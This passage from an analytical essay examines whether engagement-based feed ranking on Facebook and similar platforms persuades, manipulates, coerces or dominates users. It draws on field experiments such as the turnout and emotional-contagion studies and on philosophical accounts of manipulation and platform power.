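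Stray and colleagues make the effect sound larger by comparing it with the national trend. At the long-run rate of about 0.6 degrees a year, 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth. But in survey data that Levy cites, the rise from 1996 to 2016 was between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees, depending on which respondents are included. At those rates, 1.5 degrees equals about three to eight years of growth. A drop of that size also doesn't mean the ranking has removed whatever caused the growth.

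The researchers see their result as part of a pattern, since Levy found an effect of 0.96 degrees and Piccardi and colleagues found one of 2.1 degrees. But the three numbers measure different things. Levy compared news from the other side with news from one's own, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. The results are therefore similar only in direction and rough size.

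The null results from 2020 are compatible with this pattern. The experiment with chronological feeds could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, which is just below its detection limit. Nyhan and colleagues would probably have detected an effect of that size, but they changed the sources of posts instead of selecting posts for hostility or bridging.

There are also good reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's article about the experiment, gives three, which concern phones, friends and authors.

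The argument about phones is the easiest to quantify. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. Changing their feeds for the rest of that time would probably have a larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues' participants, who had agreed to use X daily on a computer, spent 44 minutes a day there and changed more in a week. But the effect can't simply be multiplied by ten, because in that experiment its size was not proportional to the number of hostile posts added or removed.

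Less polarised people tend to like and share posts that are less polarising, so if a ranking makes one person a little less hostile, their friends' feeds may improve too. In an experiment that changes only scattered users' feeds, most of this benefit reaches people outside the treatment group, where the researchers don't measure it.

The people who write posts could make the biggest difference, in either direction. If political parties became more negative to suit Facebook's 2018 ranking, as some told the company, a ranking that rewarded constructive posts might make them more civil. But people might also learn to score well without becoming any less hostile, for example by opening an attack with a personal story. Before their experiment began, Stray and colleagues dropped a measure of "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments. Under a ranking that used it, people could have gained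 reach just by writing more.

One-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as a single conversation with an opponent, shift the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects tend to fade. A ranking can keep having an effect for as long as the platform uses it. Stray and colleagues think their experiment gave users enough time to adjust, since companies find that this takes about three months. But the final survey came roughly three to four and a half months after the rankings started, too soon to show whether the effect would grow over several years.

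A platform could test the wider effects by changing the ranking for randomly chosen communities of connected users, so that friends and local authors adapted together. Members of the research team are instead building similar feeds for the social network Bluesky, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Users will choose whether to use these feeds. People who already dislike hostile politics may be the most likely to sign up, so comparing them with other Bluesky users would not show what the ranking had changed.

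## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Changing a feed can change people's opinions and feelings, at least slightly. Whether this wrongs them depends on how they were influenced, not on how much they changed. A friend who turns you into a vegetarian with a good argument has done nothing wrong, even though your life has changed. But if a salesman tricks you into buying a cheap umbrella, you have a complaint against him, however little the purchase affects you.

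Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation. They imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work later. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay or points out that customers shop late in summer, so the team would earn more commission. Either way, she appeals openly to their judgement and leaves the choice to them. She coerces them if she puts a gun to their heads, because that removes every acceptable alternative. A threat to fire them might not coerce them, since an employee with another job lined up can refuse.

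Someone manipulates you if they influence your decision in a way that is hidden from you. For example, they might threaten to fire you when they have no authority to do it. You would know that they were influencing you but would be wrong about how. Manipulation doesn't always involve a false belief, though. Someone who knows you feel guilty about last week's quarrel can mention it in passing to wear you down in a new one.

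On this definition, a hidden influence is one that people aren't aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Susser and colleagues, adds that people also couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out why they acted as they did. Whoever exerts the influence must intend it to be hidden. Manipulators usually exploit a vulnerability, such as a fear, a lack of information or a common error of reasoning. Susser and colleagues think we should worry more when manipulators target one person's vulnerabilities more closely.

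Susser and colleagues use two cases about drinking to argue that whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden. In one, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink, and his friends tempt him by parading the finest martinis in front of him. In the other, his friends know that he worries about his weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, without telling him why. Susser and colleagues conclude that only the friends who share the articles manipulate him, even though they help him do what he thinks best. In the martini case, he knows what his friends are doing and can take it into account.

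Many philosophers disagree that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, although the target almost always notices them. Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is coercion if the target can't resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if they can. This keeps the categories distinct, but it puts a guilt trip in the same class as a good argument. Rival accounts define manipulation as trickery, as pressure too weak to count as coercion, or as either. The choice of definition matters for feeds because a tempting video influences users openly.

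### The baseline test for coercion

Coercion can use force, as when guards lock someone in a cell, or a threat, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Kiener's *Coercion* traces the modern debate about threats largely to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. To tell them apart, we need a baseline, a situation to compare the proposal with.

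Nozick considered two baselines for telling threats from offers: what would normally happen and what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody may beat or own the slave. Nozick thought the right baseline was the one preferred by the person receiving the proposal, which makes this proposal a threat.

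Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory of coercion centres on a moral baseline and sets two conditions. First, the proposal must be wrongful, typically because it would leave the person worse off than they are entitled to be. Second, the person must be entitled to give in. Someone is entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm, for example, but not to kill a person to save some flowers from being trampled. Wertheimer also held that different baselines are useful for different questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

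Suppose Facebook told the owner of a small bakery that it would stop showing her posts to her followers unless she paid. The table compares this proposal with Nozick's example and the robber's demand.

| Proposal | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what the person is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over your money or I will kill you | Threat | Threat |
| Do this task and I won't beat you tomorrow | Offer | Threat |
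| Pay, or your followers won't see your posts | Threat | Threat only if she has a right to free distribution |

Nozick would call the Facebook proposal a threat, because the baker prefers the normal course of events. Wertheimer would first need to know what a company owes the people who use its free service, and that can't be worked out from the definition of coercion.

Some philosophers reject the moral baseline. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting properly but still seems to coerce. Joel Feinberg argued that even an offer can coerce, as when a millionaire agrees to pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. The offer takes nothing away from her, but she has no acceptable way to refuse it.

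The ordinary ranking of posts is not coercive on any of these views. When an infuriating video appears at the top of Ana's feed, nobody demands anything of her, and she faces no penalty for scrolling past. Facebook's terms of use are more like a proposal, since anyone who rejects them loses the service. Whether users have an acceptable alternative depends on what they would lose by leaving.

### The argument that engagement ranking manipulates

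The charge of manipulation is harder to dismiss. Starting from Susser and colleagues' definition, a critic of Facebook could argue as follows:

1. To influence people intentionally and covertly, by exploiting their vulnerabilities, is to manipulate them.
2. Companies that rank posts by engagement intend to influence their users.
3. The users are not aware of this influence.
4. The ranking works by exploiting the users' vulnerabilities.
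5. Therefore, companies that rank posts by engagement manipulate their users.

If manipulation can be overt, the definition in the first line is too narrow, but a wider definition would make the conclusion easier to reach. Defenders of ranking have better objections to the other premises, such as that an algorithm has no intentions, that everybody knows Facebook ranks its feed, and that appealing to people's appetites is ordinary commerce.

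### Whether anyone intends the influence

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines a woman named Alice who sees one photo after another of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. The platform then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that users like her tend to click at such moments. She buys two. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert just then, he would not have manipulated her, because he knew nothing about her mood.

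Brandon's innocence suggests that manipulation requires an intention, but Graff finds it hard to say who has one in the case of the advertisement. Few people would say the algorithm has intentions, and the employees may not have foreseen the effect. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend. Its public statements are also too carefully controlled to be good evidence of its intentions.

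The objection is weaker against Facebook than it seems. The leaked documents show that Facebook's staff chose the 2018 weights partly to get people posting again, so they intended to influence users. It is much harder to show that any of them intended to exploit a weakness or to hide what they were doing, and Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires the concealment to be intentional.

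Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a full intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others by aiming to get their way while being reckless about the means. Michael Klenk thinks that trying to influence people is manipulative if the person doing it disregards whether the method shows them any reasons to comply. A formula that adds up predicted clicks and comments, regardless of why people click, fits Klenk's description well. A catchy advertising jingle also fits the description, which suggests that it may be too broad.

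Another proposal, which Graff takes from Pepp and colleagues (2022), doesn't require intention. Instead, an influence can be manipulative only if its tendency to affect people as it does helps explain why it is there. Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in, whereas the advertisement appeared because people in her mood click on it. Graff objects that the outputs of neural networks are often impossible to explain. That can make it hard to know why a model predicts that Alice will click, but we can still explain why a post with a high predicted response appears near the top, since the ranking formula puts it there.

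### Whether a published ranking can be hidden

Facebook announced the 2018 change publicly, and Meta now lists many of the signals behind its predictions. Users still can't trace how the feed combined those signals to choose a particular video for them. But nobody understands everything that shapes their decisions, so if any gap in understanding made an influence hidden, almost all influence would be manipulation.

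The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem by asking whether a government that requires graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can tell why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoking, smokers would be relying on a false assumption about their purpose, and the influence would count as hidden.

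Whether Facebook's ranking is hidden therefore depends on what each user assumes. A user who thinks the feed shows whatever their friends consider important is wrong about why the posts are there, while one who thinks it shows whatever is likely to get a response is roughly right. Both kinds of user probably exist, so the ranking could be hidden from only some of them.

A general understanding may also not be enough. Ana can know that Facebook predicts her responses without knowing that a particular video appeared at 11 at night because she rarely scrolls past such videos when she is tired. In one example that Graff discusses, Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature gives the user's interest in personal care as the reason for a bath bomb advertisement. Such explanations do not cover why an advertisement appears at a particular moment.

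The ride company Uber's app lined up a driver's next trip before the current one had ended. Susser and colleagues think this feature was not clearly manipulative, because drivers felt pressure but understood what was happening. The same reasoning applies to a video that starts automatically when the last one finishes. Susser and colleagues do consider the maps Uber showed drivers manipulative, because they mixed actual demand with predicted demand and misled drivers about their chances of earning higher fares.

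### Whether appealing to appetite exploits a weakness

A bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street appeals to the appetites of passers-by, but few people think this is manipulation. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it the manipulation of consumer desire, and compared its target to a man assailed by demons that make him long for silk shirts and orange squash. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone. In 1997, Michael Phillips concluded from a large body of evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

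Feeds adapt to each person more than bakeries do. A baker can't make the smell stronger for the one passer-by who is trying to lose weight, but a ranking model can learn who responds to what, and when, without anyone identifying a person's weakness. It learns strengths and interests in the same way, so it can detect a love of chess as well as a weakness for gossip.

An appetite becomes a weakness when it leads people to do things they would reject on reflection. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, many participants wanted to cut their phone use and about as many didn't. So engagement ranking probably exploits a weakness in some users and serves the wishes of others. The argument that this ranking is manipulative can show at most that it sometimes manipulates some people, which is less than the argument's supporters usually conclude.

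According to a leaked Facebook strategy paper, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, the company could tell when users as young as 14 felt stressed, useless or like failures. Susser and colleagues judge that targeting teenagers with advertisements at such moments would undoubtedly be manipulative. Facebook denied doing this and said the work was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves.

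### The turnout message

Facebook has also run two well-known experiments on its users to which these definitions can be applied. In one, on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, it placed a message encouraging people to vote at the top of the News Feed for 98% of its adult American users that day. The message included a link for finding a polling place, a button for telling friends that you had voted, and the pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 1% saw the message without the pictures, and 1% saw no message. More than 61 million people took part without knowing it, according to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*.

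*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that the messages affected whether people voted, as well as what they said about voting. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records. Turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with friends' pictures than among people who saw no message. The version without the pictures made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it.

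Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, but assigned the banner at the top of the page separately from feed stories about friends who had voted. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, those assigned to both voted 0.24 percentage points more often than those assigned to neither (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), after adjusting for whether they had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.17 points and could have been due to chance.

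Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. People had about five close friends on average, so for every person the messages mobilised directly, about two more voted (5 × 0.10 ÷ 0.24). The stories in the feed had no effect on friends' voting. In total, Jones and colleagues estimate that the messages brought 270,000 people to the polls.

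Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the turnout message is closer to persuasion than to manipulation. Anyone could see that Facebook wanted people to vote, and could guess why it showed them their friends' faces. The faces may have persuaded people that voting was worthwhile, or they may have worked as social pressure, since friends could see who had clicked the button. On accounts that treat pressure as manipulation, the message might count as a mild case of it. Susser and colleagues have doubts about a similar effort in Minnesota, where the state tried to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did. Residents might have missed the purpose of that message, whereas the purpose of a message telling people to vote is obvious.

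Facebook hid the experiment from users, who did not know that some people were not shown the message or that researchers would compare names with voting records. Users can object to taking part in research without consent, but hiding the experiment doesn't make the message itself a covert influence.

Facebook assigned the messages at random. The verdict would have been different if it had shown the same message only to people it expected to vote for one party. The words and pictures would have been just as visible, but users would have wrongly assumed that everyone was getting the reminder. Like the smokers in the case of the bribed officials, they would have misunderstood the purpose of the influence they were responding to.

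### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of the feeds of 689,003 randomly selected users, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative posts (Segelken and Shackford, 2014). The researchers, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, used software that classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word, respectively. Each time a feed loaded, the system left out each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For the control groups, it left out posts at random.

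The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with the control groups.

| What Facebook reduced | Share of positive words written | Share of negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words they wrote. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to 1.4 millimetres in the earlier comparison with men's height. The researchers didn't ask anyone how they felt, so people may have matched their friends' tone without any change in mood.

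The study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. The researchers had written that users consented to such research by accepting Facebook's data policy. PNAS later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which noted that readers had raised questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out.

The contagion experiment fits Susser and colleagues' definition better than the turnout message does, because the researchers intended to influence users' emotions and users had no way of finding out. The experiment is less clearly manipulative if manipulation is a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of some ideal, for instance by making them feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. A person who becomes slightly more cheerful from reading cheerful posts has not obviously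 made a mistake.

Facebook could say that it leaves most posts out of the feed anyway, and merely chose differently for a week. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the doors just as they close can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

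The comparison shows that Facebook needs a good reason for choosing one set of posts over another, as much in its ordinary ranking as in an experiment. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down in X's feed, people's reported anger changed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary ranking decisions may therefore affect moods more than the contagion experiment did. That experiment looked worse because someone had set out to change people's emotions, which gives some support to the view that intention matters.

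### Ranking posts because they anger people

Facebook's ranking gave the same extra weight to "love" and "haha" reactions as to angry ones, so nobody had singled out anger as the emotion to provoke. But Facebook kept the weight on angry reactions even after its own data scientists had linked them to misinformation and toxicity, which looks more like the recklessness Baron describes than an innocent side effect.

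It also passes the test of explanation. If a predicted angry reaction helped lift a post to the top of Ana's feed, the post was there partly because it tends to anger people like her. However, Pepp and colleagues offer this as a necessary condition for manipulation, so meeting it doesn't prove that something is manipulation.

Ana would know that she was angry, but she might not know that the system had ranked the post highly because it predicted her anger. The influence would then be hidden from her, and she might take the post's position as a sign that the story was important. If a label on the post said "shown because people like you tend to react angrily", she could discount that influence, as the man in the first drinking case can discount his friends' martinis, though she might still read the post.

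The hardest question is whether Ana's anger counts as a weakness. If the post accurately reports that a councillor stole public money, anger is an appropriate response and not a fault on Noggle's account. If the post is false, or makes a trivial insult look like an outrage, it has led Ana into a mistake. A weight on angry reactions lifts both kinds of post equally, so it can inform people as well as manipulate them. It is therefore hard to call the weight manipulative in itself, and easier to say that it carries a risk of manipulation that Facebook knew about.

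### Judging the effect instead of the motive

In a paper in *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, Graff leaves open whether algorithmic influence is manipulation, but argues that it is wrong, other things being equal, when it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. Graff compares this to negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants can't defend itself by saying that it never intended harm.

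On this account, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that their choices fit together with their wider commitments and plans. A feed can interfere with acting for good reasons by presenting something false as a reason to act, or by wearing down people's ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. It can also lead people away from their commitments and plans by repeatedly tempting them when a passing mood makes some reason seem stronger than usual, or by wearing down the self-confidence they need to stick to their plans.

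The second requirement covers cases that honesty alone can't fix. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. The platform could tell her truthfully that it is suggesting a concert because she seems to want a more active social life, and she might agree that this is a reason to go. One concert wouldn't matter, but if similar suggestions reach her whenever she feels insecure, she may never learn French, and may later feel that the choice wasn't really hers.

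Graff doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between wrongful and harmless influence, and instead describes two warning signs. One is that an algorithm is good at detecting users' states of mind. The other is that it uses those states whenever doing so improves its results, without the restraint a decent friend would show. A platform with both features deserves investigation, although it may turn out to be harmless.

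This avoids a fruitless search for someone with bad intentions, but it requires evidence of how feeds affect people, and that evidence is thin. Graff compares algorithmic influence to asbestos, which puts people at risk even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer. Researchers know how much asbestos raises the rate of cancer, but nobody has comparable figures for how much a ranked feed reduces people's autonomy. Graff offers examples mainly as illustrations and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work.

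The requirement that the influencer could refrain is also complicated. Facebook could stop ranking posts by engagement, but it would have to use some other rule, and a chronological feed might show Alice just as many photos of parties. To hold Facebook responsible for a risk to her autonomy, one would have to show that a workable alternative poses less risk.

### What depends on the label

Each label requires different evidence. Suppose Ana complains that Facebook pushed her into quarrelling about politics. If she means that it coerced her, her complaint depends on whether she had acceptable alternatives. A chronological view that she could easily switch to would help Facebook's case. If Facebook persuaded her, she may have a complaint if what it told her was dishonest, but not merely because she changed her mind.

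If she means that it manipulated her, pointing out that she had alternatives and that the posts were honest does not fully answer her. Manipulation depends on how the influence worked, and so on whether she would have responded differently had she understood why the posts were there. Facebook could test this by explaining the ranking to a random group of users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. A large difference would suggest that the ranking's influence had depended on users not understanding it.

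Whether an influence counts as persuasion, manipulation or coercion also affects how much weight a person's choices carry. Consent given under a serious threat is normally invalid, and many philosophers think the same of consent obtained by manipulation. A similar doubt applies to clicks. Engagement-based ranking treats them as evidence of what people want, but a click that depends on exploiting a weakness the person is unaware of is poor evidence of that.

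Calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong on balance. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, since an interrogator might use it to find a bomb before it goes off. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily made news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and most users couldn't have noticed the change in their own feeds. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this might count as a hidden influence on what people believed. Many people would still defend it as a way of limiting false claims of fraud, though the defence would be stronger if Facebook had told users about it at the time.

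## The power of the platform and the freedom to refuse it

A complaint about persuasion, manipulation or coercion needs a victim, because each is something one party does to another. But even if Facebook coerced nobody and hid nothing, it would still decide which posts come first for more than 2 billion people, and it could change the rule whenever it liked. In 2018 it chose new weights in just over a month, without asking the newspapers and political parties that would have to adapt to them. Some political philosophers object to this kind of power whether or not it wrongs any particular user.

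### Small effects on very many people

Their argument is called structural because it concerns the overall distribution of power and knowledge. The philosophers accept much of the companies' defence. Targeted posts and advertisements change any one person's behaviour only slightly. One person's data is worth almost nothing, and a company must invest heavily to learn anything from it. An individual who complains of exploitation therefore has a weak case. The philosophers compare the data to a valuable jigsaw puzzle whose pieces, many of them duplicates, belong to millions of people. If a collector buys a full set without telling the sellers what the finished puzzle is worth, and then pays to have it assembled, the collector has hardly exploited any one seller.

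The sellers as a group have a better complaint. Their combined data gives the company wealth, knowledge of how people behave and the power to influence them, but the sellers never had a chance to bargain over how to divide these gains. The company also keeps most of the knowledge. The academics who studied Facebook's ranking in 2020 could do so only because Meta agreed to work with them.

Small effects on many people can add up to enough votes to decide a close election. Facebook's 2012 turnout message raised voting by an estimated 0.24 percentage points among people assigned to receive both of its parts. If a platform sent a similar reminder only to a million supporters of one party in a closely divided state, that estimate implies about 2,400 extra votes. The confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.44 points, so the gain could be as small as 300 votes or as large as 4,400. George W. Bush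 won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain described this possibility in 2014 and called it digital gerrymandering, though nobody has shown that Facebook ever did it.

The million people who got the reminder would have little to complain about, since it only encouraged them to vote. The objection is that one company could decide a close election and that voters might never find out.

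The structural argument also applies to newspaper owners and rich donors, who can influence elections too. But everyone can read and criticise the same front page, while nobody outside the company sees all the feeds. A stronger objection is that the power may be small. Switching ranking off for three months in 2020 had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes. This result limits how much power over opinion we can attribute to ranking, but it provides little evidence about ranking's power over turnout or what people write.

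### Governing by ranking

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar treats ranking as a way of governing. He calls social networks, search engines and online marketplaces "algorithmic intermediaries" because they carry communication between people and adjust it as it happens. A traditional telephone company connected calls regardless of what the callers meant to say, whereas Facebook decides whether your cousin's news reaches you at all, so it partly determines what sort of relationship the two of you have.

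Lazar distinguishes the means of governing, such as laws, algorithms or a parent's orders, from how someone uses them. They can be used to force, coerce or nudge people, or to rule something out in advance. Ranking seldom requires force. If Facebook moves a post to position 300, the post remains legal and available, but hardly anyone sees it.

He doesn't want to eliminate this power. He argues that people can exercise it properly if they use it for justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. A use of power can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, as the emergency changes after the 2020 election illustrate. Limiting false claims of fraud was a defensible end, but the procedure was poor, since the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. As for authority, Mark Zuckerberg had the final say. He controls a majority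 of the shareholder votes, but neither voters nor users chose him.

A supermarket also decides what to put at eye level without a vote, and few people think it needs political authority to do so. One could answer that Facebook arranges people's relationships and public debates, which matter more than groceries. But we accept the supermarket's choices partly because an unhappy shopper can go to another one.

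### Power held in reserve

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has long used the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master's mood lasts, so Pettit concludes that he is unfree. Pettit calls this condition domination, which means living under someone who can interfere in your choices without having to consider your interests. Unlike coercion, domination doesn't require the master to threaten anything, only to be able to.

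Uğur Aytac applies this idea to social media in *Digital Domination* (2022). A company that can remove posts or accounts can hinder citizens who want to challenge their government, and those citizens have little control over how it uses that power. Aytac adds that ranking can dominate people by making some kinds of conversation harder than others. Someone is free to discuss pensions patiently, but if the company's ranking formula rewards quarrels, few people will see the discussion, and the company has narrowed that person's choice of how to deal with fellow citizens.

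The second claim depends on how much more reach quarrels get, and the leaked documents don't give a figure for that. The first claim faces a more general difficulty, because nearly everyone has some power to interfere with others. Any driver could run you over, for example. The usual answer is that drivers don't dominate pedestrians because the law would punish them for running someone over. Facebook also faces checks from regulators, advertisers and the press. Its users may be the most important check, because if they could easily leave, the company would have to keep them content.

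### Clegg's reply

Nick Clegg made the best-known version of this argument for Facebook in the essay *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He compares the feed to a dinner made by two partners, one of whom buys the ingredients while the other decides what to cook with them. Users supply the ingredients by choosing friends, following Pages and joining groups, and the ranking works only with the posts these choices provide. Users can also hide posts, mark favourites or switch to a chronological view, and they are free to leave if they still dislike the result.

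Some evidence suggests that users can resist the feed's influence. In the Indian experiment with random posts, people went on sharing much the same mix after the platform stopped ranking posts for them, so they were not simply following the feed. Users' behaviour also constrains the company. When Facebook found in 2018 that its new ranking was reducing daily use in India, it added more video to the feed. But this constraint depends on how much people use the app, so it pushes Facebook to show them what keeps them there, which may differ from what they want on reflection.

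Clegg's comparison is also less accurate than it was, because the platform itself now chooses much of the material it shows users. In November 2025 the federal judge James Boasberg found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. Pages and groups that a user has chosen account for some of the rest, but recommended videos account for a great deal of it.

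The same ruling supports the other half of Clegg's case. Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta holds an illegal monopoly, partly because people readily turn to TikTok and YouTube instead. Someone who wants short videos can choose from several apps. A neighbourhood group or a family chat is harder to replace, because everyone in it would have to move at once.

### What leaving costs a reader

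Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists measured this problem in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, and set up the choices so that the answers could have real consequences. They then asked what the same deactivation would be worth if their fellow students had to take part too.

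| Platform | Average payment needed to leave alone | Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

The students valued both platforms by the first measure, but by the second, the average user would have paid to be rid of them. About 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed. They stayed because others did, and someone who leaves alone misses the jokes, invitations and gossip.

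In the model of the impulsive and deliberating selves, people scroll for too long because they lack self-control. The students in Bursztyn's study could have been trapped even with perfect self-control. Each was right to stay because the others stayed, so their staying is poor evidence that they approved of the platform. This weakens the claim that users could discipline a company by leaving, because they would have to coordinate their departure.

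The study is a limited test of Clegg's argument. It did not include Facebook, students may feel more pressure to keep up with one another than older people do, and leaving for four weeks is different from leaving for good. The students also put a value on the app as a whole, so the results don't show how much of their dislike came from ranking.

Refusing Facebook's ranking is much easier than leaving Facebook, since the chronological view is a few taps away. Even so, people tend to keep the default settings a company chooses. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, on topics from organ donation to consumer purchases, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effects varied widely and there was none in a few studies. The best attempts to reduce hostility by reordering posts moved people's feelings by less than a tenth of that average.

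In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants were already using the ranked feed, the default, when they joined. Most people might like ranking, or they might never change a setting. Platforms favour the first explanation. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly replied that people claim to prefer an unranked feed but engage less when they get one. A company could test this by giving half of its new users a chronological default and half a ranked one, with an equally visible switch. If nearly everyone ended up with ranking, Clegg's account would be much more credible.

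### People who need an audience

Readers can ignore a post they dislike, but a newspaper or political party depends on the ranking for anyone to see its posts, and it can't opt out of the ranking on its readers' behalf.

Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, studied how newspapers adapt by comparing the print and online headlines that the same article often has. Facebook posts usually resemble the online version. Shen matched the two versions for eleven large American newspapers from 2017 to 2024, and scored each headline by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. The *New York Times* posted one article under a headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scored −7.17, far to the left. The print headline referred to "Dismantling the Care Act" and scored zero. The method is crude for a single headline, but Shen applied it to thousands.

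On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show people less political content. In the following three weeks, average views per news post fell by about 27%, from roughly 100,000. The proportion of viewers who reacted, commented or shared stayed the same, which suggests that the drop came from the ranking change rather than a shift in readers' tastes.

The newspapers changed their posts almost at once. Before the announcement, each point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap of 0.71 points between that headline and the Facebook post. Afterwards, the gap was 0.41 points. The emotional tone of the posts did not change. Shen found no similar drop when repeating the test with dates on which Facebook had announced nothing.

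Shen's other estimates show that posts resembled the print headlines more closely after the announcement, including in their slant. Before it, a print headline one point further to the right went with a post about a third of a point further to the right. Afterwards, the figure was nearly two-thirds. This doesn't fit the idea that editors toned their posts down once slant stopped attracting views. Shen's explanation is that editors had rewritten headlines for Facebook while rewriting attracted views, and put less effort into it when they expected it to bring fewer. So the comparison is good evidence that newsrooms respond to the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking had been making them more extreme.

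For that claim, Shen relies on an economic model of how readers, the algorithm and the newspapers respond to one another. Shen estimates that Facebook's ranking nearly tripled the reward for slant compared with readers' own preferences, and that removing this extra weight would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. These estimates are much less certain than the change in headlines because they depend on assumptions about what readers value and what editors want. In the model, smaller outlets also appear to care more about visibility than larger ones, which makes sense if they have fewer other ways to reach people.

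The fall in news visibility from 2021 to 2024 shows how far Facebook can reduce an industry's audience without consulting it. But some publishers kept most of the visits to their own websites. A newspaper with subscribers and a famous name depends less on Facebook than one whose readers all arrive through the feed.

Parties also adapted to the 2018 change. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, described by Hagey and Horwitz, the social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. This is the party's own estimate, and it may have preferred to blame the algorithm rather than admit that it liked to attack. But the explanation is plausible, because a party that stayed polite while its rivals attacked would have lost reach to them. Even parties that all preferred a calmer campaign might therefore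 have ended up attacking one another. Their situation was similar to that of the students who wished Instagram would disappear.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread, so the posts available to everyone gradually change. Both groups in an experiment read posts written under the ranking, which could explain how ranking might do serious damage even though experiments find small or mixed effects on opinion. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the size of this effect. The headlines in Shen's study are some of the most direct evidence that writers adapt, but they cover only a few weeks after one announcement.

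### When dependence becomes a threat

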